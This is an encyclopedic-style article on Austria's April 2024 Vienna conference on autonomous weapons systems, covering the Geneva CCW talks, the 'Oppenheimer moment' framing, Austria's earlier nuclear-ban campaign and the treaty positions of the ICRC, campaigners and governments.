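# The 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons, "Humanity at the Crossroads"

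## Why Austria called the conference, and who came

The 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems was an international meeting about weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. Austria's foreign ministry hosted it on 29 and 30 April 2024 in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace in Vienna, and named it "Humanity at the Crossroads". Delegates from 144 states attended, along with officials from the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), academics, campaigners and people from the technology industry. They did not negotiate a treaty or make binding commitments. Austria wanted the meeting to create political pressure for a treaty on these weapons. States had discussed the weapons in Geneva for ten years without starting treaty negotiations.

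### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria defined autonomous weapons systems as those that, once activated, "select targets and apply force without further human intervention". The weapon does this using sensor data, such as a radar return or a camera image. The person who activates it may know what kind of target it will strike, but not which one or exactly when. The operator of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, picks each target.

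Some weapons of this sort have been in service for decades. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, uses radar to track incoming missiles and aircraft and a computer to classify them, and in automatic mode it fires interceptors unless the crew intervene. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, cited the Patriot at the conference as a warning about how to draft rules. The journalist Monika Ermert reported in *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems* that Sauer thought a ban based on a list of weapon types would wrongly brand many such systems "killer robots". He wanted rules about functions instead, meaning the separate steps between finding a target and firing at it.

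The older systems work within narrow limits of place, time and target. In 2024, people were worried because those limits were loosening. Participants in Vienna discussed software from the war in Ukraine that lets a drone make the final choice of target when jamming has cut its link to the pilot.

States disagree even on what to call these weapons. UN documents usually speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Austria rejects the word "lethal" because international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, protects civilians from injury as well as death. India, Israel and Russia have insisted on keeping it. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that after more than a decade states still had no agreed definition. Most were content with a working description close to Austria's, while Russia and Türkiye wanted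 a definition settled before any talk of regulation, a demand that can also delay such talks.

### Ten years of talks in Geneva

States had been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The talks began in May 2014 and since 2017 have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any member of the treaty may join. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

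CCW members decide by consensus, and in practice one objecting state can stop a decision. The clearest case before Vienna came in December 2021. The CCW's expert group had met for 20 days that year, more than ever before, and its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had drafted recommendations for the upcoming five-yearly review conference. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations, wrote in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) that the draft had included a mandate to "negotiate an instrument", but that on the last day a small group of states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to remove the draft's substance.

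Laura Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), spread the blame less evenly. By that account many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle, while India, Turkey and the United States objected that the draft went further than anything the group had agreed before. On the result the two accounts match. The group's conclusions shrank to a few paragraphs, one of which recorded only that members had considered various proposals and reached no consensus. The review conference then adopted a weaker mandate, to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave the group ten days of meetings for 2022 when most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Sixteen states, Austria and Germany among them, complained in a joint statement that countries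 should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". (The rule was still at work in November 2026, when, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".)

Russia and the United States, which both objected and had vetoes, gave different arguments. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States preferred a non-binding code of conduct, arguing that existing law does not explicitly require a human to take part in every decision and that more accurate weapons might improve compliance with it. Both governments could also point out that there was still no agreement on what a treaty would cover.

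During 2021, support grew for a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. An early version, which grew out of a French and German proposal, would have banned "fully" autonomous systems and regulated "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could draw that line in practice. Opinion shifted towards banning weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulating how forces use the others.

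Almost everyone accepts a ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law, since using them is already illegal, but states disagree about what else to ban. When the GGE met in 2024, Austria, Mexico and Pakistan argued for also banning systems whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace back to a responsible person, and the United States disagreed. New Zealand and Pakistan wanted to allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects, never people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such a categorical limit, arguing that what is lawful depends on the circumstances. For the weapons that remain legal, treaty supporters mostly ask for "meaningful human control", the requirement that people understand a weapon, limit its use and answer for what it does, though states also disagree about exactly what that phrase means.

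So two states can both endorse the two-tier approach and still want very different treaties. Still, by the spring of 2024, the approach was the closest thing governments had to a shared plan.

### The steps that led to Vienna

After the failure of 2021, the states that wanted a treaty also began to work outside the CCW. Austria delivered a joint statement on behalf of 70 states at the UN General Assembly in 2022. Costa Rica hosted the first of a series of regional conferences in February 2023, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Luxembourg and the Philippines also held meetings. In Trinidad and Tobago that September, 15 Caribbean states endorsed a declaration on the human impact of the weapons. The last regional conference was in Sierra Leone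 on 17 and 18 April 2024, less than two weeks before Vienna, and the West African states there also called for urgent treaty negotiations.

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric issued a joint appeal (ICRC, 2023). They asked states to open negotiations on a binding instrument and finish them by 2026, which gave the campaign a deadline. They wanted a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms, and called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". For all other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long a force may use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also wanted a human supervisor to be able to step in and switch the weapon off. They answered Russia's legal argument fairly directly, writing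 that existing law does apply but that, without a specific agreement, each state can read its general rules differently.

Austria then turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. With a group of states from several regions, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, it proposed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists Belarus, India, Mali and Russia as voting against, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye among those abstaining. It does not list the United States in either group.

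The resolution contained no mandate to negotiate. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems, and to report back in 2024, when the subject would be on the Assembly's agenda for the first time. This request gave Austria its opportunity. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat in Geneva who had worked on the resolution, explained in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that the conference summary would go to the Secretary-General in May as one of many contributions. Alexander Kmentt, who ran the foreign ministry's disarmament department and organised the conference, told Ermert that the aim was to get the strongest possible UN report that July.

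On 17 April 2024, members of all parties in the Austrian parliament also passed a motion urging the government to keep working for a binding instrument.

### The rival route of voluntary rules

In November 2023 the US State Department had released a voluntary alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the US submission for the same UN report, the declaration's ten measures apply to all military uses of AI, so it covers much more than autonomous weapons, but it asks much less of the states that join than a treaty would. Its premise, as Michael Klare (2024) summarised it in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, is that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses on the battlefield, provided that forces use them lawfully and "within a responsible human chain of command and control".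 The United Kingdom and several other allies favoured this approach. Klare (2024) noted in an earlier article, *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, that the United States had convened its own conference in March, weeks before the one in Vienna.

Austria politely called the declaration "complementary" to the UN work. Bilgeri was blunter, writing that soft law would not be enough to stop states from pushing the boundaries. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch went further in the group's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024), arguing that voluntary measures "only pave the way for a future of automated killing". That seems too strong, since a state can follow a voluntary code and later join a treaty. The more practical worry for treaty supporters was that a government could cite the code as a reason not to negotiate.

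### Programme and speakers

The meeting opened with speeches, moved on to two high-level panels and four expert panels, and ended with statements from the floor. Austria had at first planned a single high-level panel, listed in the provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), as "The need for regulation – action – partnership". The title strongly suggests that Austria favoured regulation.

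Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg gave the opening speech and called the present "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". Attendees also heard a message from Pope Francis. The keynote speaker was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and later the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"* reported.

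The list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives a fair idea of who played the main roles. The first high-level panel, on whether humans are losing control, included Schallenberg, Tallinn, Spoljaric of the ICRC, the foreign ministers of Bangladesh and Costa Rica, and a Norwegian state secretary. The second, on how to move forward, included the foreign ministers of Albania and Sierra Leone, a senior official from Sri Lanka, the UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Neither panel included a minister from a major military power.

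Each expert panel had five speakers and took questions afterwards.

| Panel | Subject | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New technology and the shape of future conflict | Agnès Callamard (Amnesty International), Franz-Stefan Gady (defence analyst) |
| 2 | Human control and accountability under the law | Cordula Dröge (ICRC), Harold Koh (Yale), Frank Sauer, Richard Moyes (Article 36) |
| 3 | Human dignity and the ethics of algorithms | Peggy Hicks (UN human rights office), Fan Yang (Xiamen University) |
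| 4 | Future relations between humans and technology | Patricia Lewis (Chatham House), Kenneth Payne (King's College London) |

The second panel came closest to discussing what a treaty would contain. Moyes, whose organisation Article 36 works on weapons law, said that meaningful control requires a commander to be able to judge what the weapon will do in a given situation, but not to understand every algorithm. Limits on the area and duration of the weapon's use matter a great deal for that judgment, and Moyes would ban weapons that nobody can limit in this way.

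Austria co-chaired each expert panel with another country. Three of the four partners, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica, had hosted regional conferences. The fourth was the Netherlands, whose ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the GGE. These choices linked the Vienna meeting to the earlier work in Geneva and in the regions.

On the second afternoon, 56 delegations (including Palestine) and six campaign groups spoke. The speakers included the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, Türkiye, Japan and South Korea, as well as small states like San Marino and Kiribati. India and Israel, which both invest heavily in military AI, do not appear among the speakers.

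### How many came

Attendance figures differ. Austria counted "over 1000 participants" in its UN submission, including delegates from 144 states, and Klare and Human Rights Watch give the same figures. An agency report in the Shepparton News, written around the opening speech, mentioned envoys from 143 countries. The Decoder counted almost 900 participants, and Vindobona's *Vienna Conference Ended with Call for Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) reported more than 900 representatives from 142 countries. The lower numbers probably come from registrations at the start of the meeting and the higher ones from a final tally. But Vindobona published on 6 May, after the conference ended, so its writer would have had to reuse an early figure. Austria's count is the best available, and the differences are too small to matter.

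Austria also called the conference the largest global gathering so far on this issue. Stop Killer Robots was more careful in *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, calling it the biggest such gathering "outside of the UN".

### What an open meeting could do that Geneva could not

One advantage for Austria was that its conference was open to states outside the CCW, which had 126 parties in 2024, compared with 193 members of the United Nations. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, told a meeting of Asian and Pacific governments that the convention lacked members especially in their region, although cheap autonomous weapons would spread everywhere. The conference was also open to states that seldom have the staff to follow the Geneva talks.

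The conference could also have a wider agenda than the GGE, which concentrates on humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. Two weeks before the conference, Kmentt explained at a webinar that the government wanted a broader discussion than the group's mandate allows, according to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024) by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). In Vienna, speakers could discuss human rights, police use, arms races and the danger of armed groups getting hold of the weapons, without first settling whether these subjects belonged on the agenda.

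The absence of binding decisions mattered most. Kmentt had announced at the same webinar that there would be no negotiated outcome document, only a chair's summary that Austria would send to the Secretary-General. Delegations did not have to approve the summary, so none could veto it or delete parts of it. A government that disliked it could only decline to associate itself with it.

A drawback of the conference was that Russia, China and the United States could attend and speak without conceding anything. In a speech to the conference, published as *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, Ambassador in den Bosch argued for continuing the talks in Geneva, reminding delegates that the states that matter most in this field take an active part in the GGE. The group also had a stronger mandate than before, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature",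 and was due to report to the next review conference in 2026. Aguirre considered the CCW "a dead end" and wanted the General Assembly to negotiate a treaty. Klare thought most participants leaned toward the same view.

Austria did not go that far in public. Its UN submission praised the work of the GGE. When Ermert asked Kmentt whether Vienna was the prelude to a separate treaty process, like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, the ambassador answered that the talks must lead to negotiations soon, "in whatever format these are possible".

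## The "Oppenheimer moment" and Austria's campaign against nuclear weapons

### Schallenberg's argument

Schallenberg's opening speech was mostly an argument about timing. According to Weiss's *At the Crossroads*, he said that autonomous weapons would soon fill the world's battlefields and that technology was racing ahead "while politics is lagging behind". Klare reported that Schallenberg also described a "ring of fire" of spreading wars from Ukraine to the Middle East and the Sahel, and warned that the time for preventive rules was running out. Andreas Bilgeri argued in *Ethik und Militär* that wars feed the demand for such weapons, and that if governments wait, the most advanced states will act first and everyone else will have to accept the result.

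Schallenberg's other main claim was moral. He wanted the decision about "who lives and who dies" to stay with human beings. This claim does not depend on any deadline. More accurate weapons would not satisfy it either, so the American argument that precise weapons may improve compliance with the law does little to answer it. He also listed practical dangers, such as faulty or biased algorithms and terrorists getting hold of the technology. The Decoder reported an appeal to people outside government to "raise your voices".

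The weak point in the argument about timing is that the wars make rules more urgent but also make governments less willing to accept any. Kmentt acknowledged to Weiss that the geopolitical situation made agreement very difficult.

### What the comparison claims

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with them in August 1945, he argued for international control of atomic energy. He contributed many of the ideas in a US report of March 1946 that proposed an international authority to control the world's uranium and run the plants that could turn it into bomb material. That June the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, the Americans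 wanted the controls first, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Kmentt told Weiss that after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer, Einstein and others warned about nuclear weapons and pushed for regulation. He said leading AI experts were now giving similar warnings, and that governments should act while prevention was still possible. But Oppenheimer and Einstein campaigned after the bomb had killed well over 100,000 people. The closer parallel seems to be the chance to prevent an arms race, which governments missed in 1946.

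### The same comparison, the opposite lesson

Others had made the comparison before Schallenberg. Alex Karp, the head of the US software company Palantir, published the essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* in The New York Times on 25 July 2023, four days after Christopher Nolan's film about Oppenheimer opened. Fortune (2023) called Karp "the latest of many", including Nolan, to liken AI to the bomb. Karp (2023) also wrote that computing had reached a "crossroads", the word Austria later chose for its conference.

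Karp wanted the United States to build the weapons. He acknowledged that combining weapons with autonomous software brings risks and wanted barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, air traffic control or defence networks. But he thought a halt would be a mistake, because America's adversaries would carry on and because a country needs a credible threat of force to negotiate well. Karp's company, Palantir, makes software that helps US and allied forces select targets, and he told readers that the company had a stake in the debate.

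Karp ended with Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb quickly, while Kmentt had in mind Einstein's warnings against the bomb after 1945. Both references are historically accurate, so they cannot settle the two men's disagreement over whether rivals would hold back if someone offered them rules. The failure of the 1946 plan is some evidence for Karp's view that they would not. The later treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited nuclear tests and missiles are evidence against it, although they came only after years of an arms race.

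### Where the analogy breaks down

The 1946 plan was at least conceivable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors can find. An autonomous weapon needs a drone or other carrier, a sensor and software, and civilians also use much of this technology. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, said that students with a 3-D printer and basic programming skills could now make drones able to cause "widespread casualties", according to Tirone (2024), in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes*. He may have overestimated what students can do, but the parts are cheap and easy to buy. Kmentt drew the same contrast with nuclear weapons in his 2026 speech to Asian and Pacific governments, saying that autonomous weapons "are not WMD" (weapons of mass destruction).

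During the conference, Kmentt had concluded from this that a "classical approach to arms control doesn't work". He told Tirone this was because the problem is a combination of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and not a single weapon. Tirone inferred that states might have to make do with export controls and existing humanitarian law. Yet Kmentt told Weiss that the challenge was to start negotiating a treaty. The two statements are consistent if the treaty governs how armed forces use these weapons but not who may own the parts. Such a treaty would have little in common with the control plan that Oppenheimer helped to design.

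Autonomous weapons also arrive less visibly than nuclear weapons did. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt that a new weapon existed. Autonomy is added in steps, often through software updates, and a drone that chooses its own target may look exactly like one with a pilot. In her speech to the conference, published by the ICRC, Spoljaric said that reports of autonomous weapons in current wars were hard to verify. If the Red Cross cannot tell whether armies have used them, the "Oppenheimer moment" cannot be clearly dated, and a government that breaks a future treaty could plausibly deny it.

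Some participants thought the Oppenheimer moment had passed. Frank Sauer pointed to drones in Ukraine that already pick their own targets when jammed. According to Ermert, Sauer compared the Oppenheimer moment to the first atomic test, said it was over, and preferred to speak of a "Hiroshima moment". A Dutch representative instead suggested a "Grotius moment", which put the emphasis on writing law. Hugo Grotius was a seventeenth-century jurist and a founder of international law.

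Blinding laser weapons are a better precedent for making rules before a weapon is in use. *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) reports that Laurent Gisel of the ICRC cited them, at an online conference Austria held in September 2021, as a case where new rules had brought clarity. Members of the CCW banned these lasers in 1995, before they were in general use, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. They gave up little by joining, because the lasers had no great military value, whereas armies expect much more from autonomy.

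The scale of destruction differs too. The Scientific American opinion article *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* accepted Schallenberg's comparison in full and warned of another "Destroyer of Worlds". That warning overstates the danger of the weapons now in use, which kill far fewer people at a time than a nuclear bomb. Large swarms might change this, but the more immediate danger is that armies and armed groups will use the weapons often. Fear of retaliation has helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons since 1945, but nothing comparable discourages the use of cheap drones.

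### Doubts in Riyadh

Austria hosted a session called "An Oppenheimer Moment" at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, in Riyadh on 16 December 2024. Several of the invited speakers objected to the title. Ernst Noorman, a Dutch ambassador, was "very wary of drawing historical parallels", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, recalled that he and other experts had spent a day and a half discussing whether nuclear deterrence held lessons for cybersecurity, and had concluded that the two were quite different. AI had already spread everywhere, and Cerf doubted that any policy could succeed without the technical means to enforce it.

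Jimena Viveros, a Mexican lawyer who had also spoken in Vienna, gave the fullest version of the objection. She argued that governments developed the atomic bomb in secret and then hardly used it, because each side feared destruction. AI had civilian and military uses from the start, its code is often open to anyone, and it is harder to trace than a uranium plant. Viveros still wanted a binding treaty, overseen by a central body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But that agency can do its job largely because nuclear material is traceable, so her point about the difficulty of tracing AI counts against creating a similar body for it.

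The best reply came from the moderator, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who understood an Oppenheimer moment as a challenge to researchers to recognise their responsibility for what they create. On this reading, the warning holds even if the technical parallels fail. But the phrase also becomes narrower, since an appeal to conscience gives diplomats no guidance on what to put in a treaty.

Ram Mohan, an internet executive, said engineers do not yet know how to test such systems properly, and he wanted more research before anyone wrote a treaty. Kevin Whelan of Amnesty International answered that human control is a legal standard, not a technical one, and that a treaty should ban any weapon that cannot meet it. On this view, not knowing how a system will behave is a reason not to deploy it. This is a strong answer, but governments would still need a way to test which weapons meet the standard.

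### How Austria helped to ban nuclear weapons

Austria had another reason to bring up nuclear weapons. Ten years earlier, in the same palace, it had hosted a conference that led to a treaty banning them. The initiative grew out of frustration among many governments and campaigners, who believed that the nuclear-armed states were failing to disarm (Baum, 2015). They stopped debating deterrence on those states' terms and asked what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors.

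| Date | Step | States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Conference in Oslo, Norway | 127 attended |
| February 2014 | Conference in Nayarit, Mexico | 146 attended |
| 8–9 December 2014 | Conference in Vienna | 158 attended |
| From 2015 | Endorsements of Austria's pledge | 127 in the end |
| 23 December 2016 | General Assembly mandate to negotiate | 113 for, 35 against, 13 abstaining |
| 7 July 2017 | Adoption of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining |
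| 22 January 2021 | Treaty enters into force | 50 ratifications required |
| 21–23 June 2022 | First meeting of parties, in Vienna | 49 parties and 34 observers |

*Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* (Reif, 2015) reports that the 2014 Vienna conference was the largest of the three and had the widest agenda. Delegates discussed health, farming, migration, the economy and the risk of an accidental launch. Kmentt chaired the meeting and read a summary for which Austria alone took responsibility.

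Austria unexpectedly followed the summary with a national pledge to work with others to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Peace and Health Blog's *The Austrian Pledge* (2014) reported the wording the same day. It did not mention a treaty, but Rebecca Johnson of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, observed that it was widely taken as a commitment to start a process towards a ban. The pledge bound only Austria, but other governments could join it, and as they did, it became the Humanitarian Pledge in May 2015.

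That same month, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also works by consensus, ended without an agreed document. Supporters of a ban then went to the General Assembly, which set up a working group. The group met in Geneva in 2016 and recommended negotiations, which the Assembly then authorized. Diplomats finished the text in New York after about four weeks of talks, in two sessions between late March and early July 2017. None of the nuclear-armed states took part. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, cast the single vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained.

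The parties first met in 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and while Russia was making nuclear threats. They condemned "any and all nuclear threats" and agreed on a plan of 50 actions, according to *A Week of Resistance, Celebration and Hope* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which had coordinated the campaigners throughout. The observers included Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, all NATO members that reject the treaty.

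### Kmentt's part in both campaigns

Kmentt worked on both efforts. He was one of the main designers of the humanitarian initiative, which went from a non-binding summary to a treaty in less than three years, and in 2022 he presided over the first meeting of the treaty's parties. He then organised the 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons, where he again read out the summary. By 2026 he was Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva.

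Austria had also taken part in earlier campaigns of this kind. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel landmines, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention. Austria wrote the first drafts of that treaty, which states signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Ten years later Austria belonged to the small group, led by Norway, that moved negotiations on cluster munitions out of the CCW in the same way, and it hosted one of the preparatory conferences in December 2007. States adopted the treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008. Acheson and Pytlak reported that Schallenberg, speaking at Austria's online conference in 2021, recalled the work with campaigners on both bans as a good experience.

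### What Austria repeated in 2024 and what it changed

The 2024 conference largely followed the pattern of Austria's 2014 conference on nuclear weapons. Austria again invited all states, built on earlier meetings in other countries and framed the weapons as a danger to people, not only as a matter of military balance. Campaigners played a large part in both conferences; Stop Killer Robots alone brought 60 people in 2024. Pope Francis sent a message to both. Austria turned to the General Assembly earlier on autonomous weapons, winning its first resolution on them before the conference rather than after it.

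The humanitarian case was harder to make against autonomous weapons than against nuclear weapons. Survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests could describe what had happened to them, but speakers in 2024 had to rely mostly on forecasts and on battlefield reports that were difficult to confirm.

Austria also issued no new pledge, so governments could not sign up to a commitment to seek a treaty. The campaign group Article 36 judged the two meetings differently. In 2014 its representative Thomas Nash said "we have everything we need for a diplomatic process to start", according to the group's *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons*. In 2024 its director, Richard Moyes, told Weiss that states were not yet at the stage of drafting a treaty and were still building confidence that one was possible.

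Austria had good reasons for this caution. The nuclear campaign sought a complete ban, which the nuclear-armed states were certain to reject, so it lost little by going ahead without them. Austria wanted to ban only some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, and rules on use work best if the countries with the most advanced armies accept them. The potential coalition was also broader than the nuclear one. Klare listed Germany, Belgium and Pakistan among the governments that supported treaty negotiations in Vienna. All three had stayed away from the nuclear ban talks, Pakistan as a nuclear power and the other two as members of NATO. Austria might have lost some of these supporters if it had broken with the CCW early.

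### Whether a treaty needs the military powers

The nuclear precedent can look discouraging because no nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW and the treaty has not led any state to dismantle a warhead. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would likewise leave some of the leading developers free to continue. Noorman said in Riyadh that having the large military states in the CCW group makes its talks harder but would make any agreement much more effective.

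Supporters reply that a treaty can change what countries regard as acceptable, even those that have not joined it. ICAN argues that each new member strengthens the stigma against nuclear weapons, and it points to 37 investors, with about €230 billion under management, that backed the treaty in 2022. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* reported that Spoljaric said in Vienna that the treaties on mines and chemical weapons were saving lives, although some states had never ratified them. Moyes told Weiss that highly militarised states do not want any limits on their options, so a wider majority has to set them.

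Landmines are the best evidence for this reply. The United States never joined the ban, but for decades it used almost no anti-personnel mines, and the legal trade in them nearly disappeared. The norm has limits, however. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

Autonomous weapons probably fall somewhere between mines and nuclear bombs in how effective a treaty against them could be. Because they are cheap, dozens of states may come to own them, so a treaty could bind many users even if the great powers stayed out. The TPNW could not do that because none of its members has nuclear weapons. But while a group of retired American generals said publicly in 1996 that their forces could do without anti-personnel mines, few commanders who had watched the drone war in Ukraine would have said the same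 about autonomy in 2024.

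## What campaigners, the Red Cross and governments wanted, and what the chair's summary said

In Vienna, the ICRC had one of the most definite positions on which autonomous weapons a treaty should forbid.

### The Red Cross position

Commanders already have a duty to judge, before an attack, whether the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military gain. In *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference*, ICRC President Spoljaric (2024) asked how anyone could judge this without knowing "exactly what, or where or when an autonomous weapon will strike". She therefore wanted a ban on unpredictable weapons, particularly to prevent force controlled by "opaque machine learning algorithms".

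She also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, because she thought it dehumanising to leave life-and-death decisions to sensors and software. Her other reason was that a sensor may fail to recognise people whom the law protects, including civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Because the ban would cover only direct targeting, an army could still send an autonomous weapon against tanks, even if the strikes killed the crews. For all other autonomous weapons, Spoljaric asked for restrictions on design and use, as in the joint appeal of 2023.

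If engineers made autonomous weapons more predictable, the ban on unpredictable ones would cover fewer weapons, but the ban on targeting people would remain just as broad. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom had already objected to such a categorical limit in Geneva.

Spoljaric told governments that thought existing law sufficient that humanitarian law "is not static" and that states had adopted seven new treaties in this field within three decades. This proves that states can add to the law, but not that they need to do so for autonomous weapons. She based her case for that need on her point about judging civilian harm.

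### The campaigners

Before the conference, campaigners held their own forum, "Action at the Crossroads". Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the Dutch peace organisation PAX organised it in partnership with the Austrian government, and it included panels, discussions and art. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* dates the forum to 28 April, the day before the conference began. Reaching Critical Will's *2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) gives 27 April, but that page was an advance notice, so 28 April is more likely.

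The Stop Killer Robots campaigners at the conference wanted a treaty that keeps life-and-death decisions away from machines, and they wanted the negotiations to be transparent and inclusive. The campaign's member groups had worked out the treaty's content in more detail. According to Human Rights Watch, most supporters of a treaty wanted to ban both autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people.

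Richard Moyes of Article 36 treated human control as two duties, to understand a weapon in its setting and to limit its use. This approach does not require a list of banned technologies. The same software might be acceptable in a weapon that monitors a small area of open sea for an hour but unacceptable in one that operates across a city for a week.

At a side event, Moyes added that legal reviews of new weapons would help to enforce a treaty but could not replace one. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which gave the group its name, already requires many states to carry out such reviews. Andreas Bilgeri wrote in *Ethik und Militär* that it is unclear how lawyers can review a system that is still learning, because it may behave differently after they have approved it.

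Article 36 wanted the ban on targeting people as well. In *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, Minor (2024) asked governments that had voiced general worries about ethics and biased algorithms to recognise that weapons targeting people raise the most fundamental ethical issues. A government could hope to fix bias with better data, but the objection to a machine choosing a person to kill would remain even if the algorithm made no mistakes.

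Minor also cited reports about AI systems that suggested targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, as a warning of what happens when armies pursue speed and treat people as "data points". These systems were not autonomous weapons as the conference used the term, since people still decided on the strikes.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had also stressed the targeting of people in his keynote. He and the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, were both impatient with the CCW talks in Geneva. Computer Weekly reported that Tallinn called the CCW "completely paralysed" by its consensus rule. Aguirre wanted the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty instead, and he also responded to two common objections.

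One argument was that states must first agree on a definition. The British government had refused to adopt one, saying it would be "a gift to our adversaries". Aguirre called the demand for a definition an excuse and pointed out that the treaty on biological weapons has no precise definitions either. But that treaty does not need a detailed list, because it forbids germs and toxins that have no peaceful purpose. A treaty that leaves many military uses of autonomy legal has to state more clearly which uses it forbids.

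The other objection was that a treaty would leave its members exposed to states that ignored it. Aguirre answered that members could still develop defences against autonomous weapons. This partly answers the objection, but the best defence against a fast swarm may itself be autonomous. A treaty would then have to allow autonomous defences, and a ban limited to weapons that target people would allow them.

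### What governments asked for

Most ministers spoke more generally, but Norway's state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, wanted a ban on weapons that operate outside all human control and binding rules to clarify how humanitarian law applies to AI-powered weapons. Petersson also made an argument aimed at soldiers that forces make their own operations less effective when they break humanitarian law, and gave Gaza as an example. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that voluntary measures would not be enough and partly blamed mistrust among the major powers for the lack of progress.

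In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria said it wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control, and those that target people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". This qualification leaves open whether a weapon could ever target people without violating their dignity. The ban proposed by the ICRC covers all autonomous weapons that target people.

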